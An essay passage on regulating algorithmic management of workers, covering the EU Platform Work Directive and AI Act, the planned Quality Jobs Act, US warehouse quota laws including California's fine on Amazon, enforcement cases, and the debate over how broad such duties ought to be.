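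None of these duties depends on intent. A worker whose rights a platform has infringed can claim correction or compensation without showing why the infringement happened. Data protection authorities enforce the duties of notice, explanation and review, with fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that a fine under data protection law requires an intentional or negligent infringement. The same condition presumably applies to fines for breaching these duties, so a platform could be fined for carelessness but not for an error that nobody could have avoided.

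A directive binds governments, which have to write it into national law before workers can rely on it fully against a private company. Only 4 of the 27 member states (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) met the deadline of 2 December 2026. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had partly implemented the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli report that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft law by the day before the deadline. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken their existing labour laws, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*.

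### The AI Act and the planned Quality Jobs Act

The EU's AI Act covers more areas of life than the Platform Work Directive, but fewer kinds of software. Its list of high-risk uses covers many of the settings in which allocation systems have harmed people. It includes recruiting staff, monitoring their performance, and allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or traits. It also includes public authorities' decisions to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits and services, and the setting of priorities for emergency services.

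However, the AI Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people have written. The Arkansas home-care algorithm, which worked like a flowchart, would therefore probably fall outside the Act, as would the courier firm's linear program. A state that used a flowchart to halve somebody's care could have no duties to them under the Act, but it would have to meet many requirements if it used machine learning to make the same cut.

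The Act requires risk management, data quality checks and human oversight for systems on the high-risk list. People seriously affected by a decision can also ask for an explanation of the part a listed system played in it. The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*), without changing the obligations. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of such systems, and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) that the amendment only delayed the requirements. People who want the protections have the opposite complaint, that they must wait longer for them.

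A company can break the AI Act without intending to. When an authority sets the fine, it must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent.

Most people managed by software do not work for platforms. In a survey by the EU agency Eurofound, 19 per cent of workers said that software monitored their performance, 18 per cent that it allocated their tasks and 10 per cent that it determined their working hours, according to Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026). The figure for working hours is well below the one in four from the European Commission's survey mentioned earlier, possibly because the surveys asked different questions.

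The Commission's answer is the Quality Jobs Act, which is to include a chapter on algorithmic management. At the end of November 2026 the act was still in preparation, and the commissioner responsible, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December. Without a text, nobody can say whether liability under the act will depend on intent. Adoption by the Commission would only start the legislative process. The Platform Work Directive took five years to go from proposal to the deadline for national implementation, and at that pace the new rules would bind employers around the end of 2031.

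### Warehouse quotas in the United States

Several American states regulate warehouse quotas directly. Since January 2022, California's Assembly Bill 701 has required large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of every quota, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and the possible penalty for falling short. Employers may not punish workers for missing an undisclosed quota, or enforce one that leaves no time to take meal or rest breaks, use the toilet or follow safety rules. Workers who believe a quota breaks these rules can request their own speed data for the past 90 days. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws.

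An employer breaks the California law if it fails to disclose a quota or enforces a forbidden one, whatever its reasons. Motive matters only for retaliation. If an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a complaint or a request for data, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

In 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon 5.9 million dollars, or 100 dollars for each of 59,017 violations at two warehouses. Amazon appealed, saying that it had no fixed quotas and judged workers against the performance of the whole site. The commissioner considered this peer comparison exactly what the law was meant to prevent. The dispute matters for tightening targets because an employer can't write down in advance a number that depends on how fast everyone else works next week. Amazon's reading would let a company avoid the duty to notify workers of quotas by using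 a target that changes. If the commissioner is right, Amazon would have to tell workers what speed will keep them safe from a warning, which would make the target much harder to raise unnoticed.

Some of these laws also tie investigations to injury rates. California's labour commissioner has to consider an investigation when a warehouse or employer has an injury rate at least one and a half times the industry average. Minnesota must open one when the rate is at least 30 per cent above average. Whether a company meets these thresholds could depend on which average is used. Amazon's injury rate in 2023 was 6.54, which is 21 per cent above the national average of 5.4 for large warehouses, including its own, and would meet neither threshold. It would meet both if Amazon were compared only with other warehouses, because its rate was nearly double theirs.

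The California fine is evidence that a state can enforce disclosure, but not that fewer people got hurt. Amazon's national injury rate fell in the year the California law took effect, but most of its warehouses were in other states. A useful study would compare injury rates at sites in states with and without a quota law, before and after the law took effect. This comparison is easier because the states acted in different years, and employers already file injury figures for individual sites with the federal government. Researchers would also have to check whether clinics and managers had changed what they recorded.

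### Whether workers and managers can agree on a design

The OECD tested a duty to consult workers before a system is introduced, which comes even earlier than notice. Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, describes a laboratory experiment in three German manufacturing firms. Workers tried a simulated algorithmic management system, which the researchers altered in ways that affected productivity and the quality of the work. Workers, managers and members of the works councils (the elected bodies that represent employees in German firms) then discussed how the system should operate. They agreed on a design that they judged would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

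This is encouraging because it suggests that the participants knew of improvements that the original design had missed. But the main result is their own judgement of a simulation. The firms did not run the agreed design for a year and measure output, strain or injuries. German works councils also have legal powers over new technology, so managers there have more reason to compromise than in countries where they can simply announce a system. Milanez calls for larger studies in other sectors and countries.

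Duties can also fail after they become law. In Spain, researchers examined a delivery platform a year after the Riders' Law took effect. Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers but how will platforms react* reports that the authorities had enforced no penalties against it (q = 0 in the earlier formula), although labour inspectors and even the company's middle managers knew about the problems. The company had made only cosmetic changes. Enforcement has since become tougher. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Spain is pursuing the delivery platform Glovo for roughly 450 million euros in unpaid contributions and penalties.

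Some cases have succeeded under existing law. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. The system recorded absences but not the reasons for them. In August 2026, before the Directive's deadline, Dutch regulators fined Uber 825 million euros for dismissing drivers through automated systems. Simet and Bacciarelli welcome such victories but argue that workers should not have to win their rights "one lawsuit at a time".

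### How broadly to regulate

Labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that the Quality Jobs Act should set minimum rights in every sector and for every kind of workplace software, mainly because existing rules leave gaps. The Directive protects only platform work, the AI Act misses software that doesn't count as AI, and data protection law concerns personal data, so an employer could handle workers' data properly and still set an impossible target. Aloisi and De Stefano would require risk assessments before and during use, independent human review, and the suspension of harmful systems. Unions would negotiate over a system's introduction and design instead of hearing about it shortly before installation.

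These duties would also keep the employer responsible when a vendor supplies the software, while making the vendor accountable for faults in it. The lack of a clear rule seems to worry managers. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, the most commonly reported concern about these tools was unclear accountability when a decision was wrong.

CEPS took the opposing view in a 2025 commentary, arguing that regulation should target "harmful design choices and governance gaps, not optimisation itself". The same software that cuts labour costs could also keep weekly hours within limits, protect rest periods or match people with tasks they want to learn. Heavy rules for all such tools might discourage employers from using them in these ways. The experiment at Gap gives this view some indirect support, because managers there made schedules steadier while the software kept running.

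The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. CEPS also wants workers involved in the design, tests of how a system affects them, and explicit obligations on job quality, and it does not trust employers to assess the risks alone. Aloisi and De Stefano do not propose to ban optimisation. The two sides disagree mostly about whether the duties should begin whenever an employer uses such a system or only when there is reason to think its design is harmful.

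The broader approach is more convincing on notice and monitoring. The model leaves out the omitted interest, so nobody can tell from the model alone whether the design is harmful. If regulators require monitoring only after they have evidence of harm, the harm may go undetected for a long time. The narrower approach is more convincing on prohibitions and orders to change a system, because by then somebody can point to a specific problem, such as a lost break or a target that forces people to run.

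Cost is still a fair objection to general duties, especially for small firms. It would be unreasonable to require an impact study every two years from a café that plans its shifts in a spreadsheet. The duties could increase with how much people stand to lose and how quickly they would be harmed. The café might owe its staff a one-sentence explanation of how it chooses who works on Saturday. An agency that can halve someone's home care should have a person check the decision before cancelling any visits.
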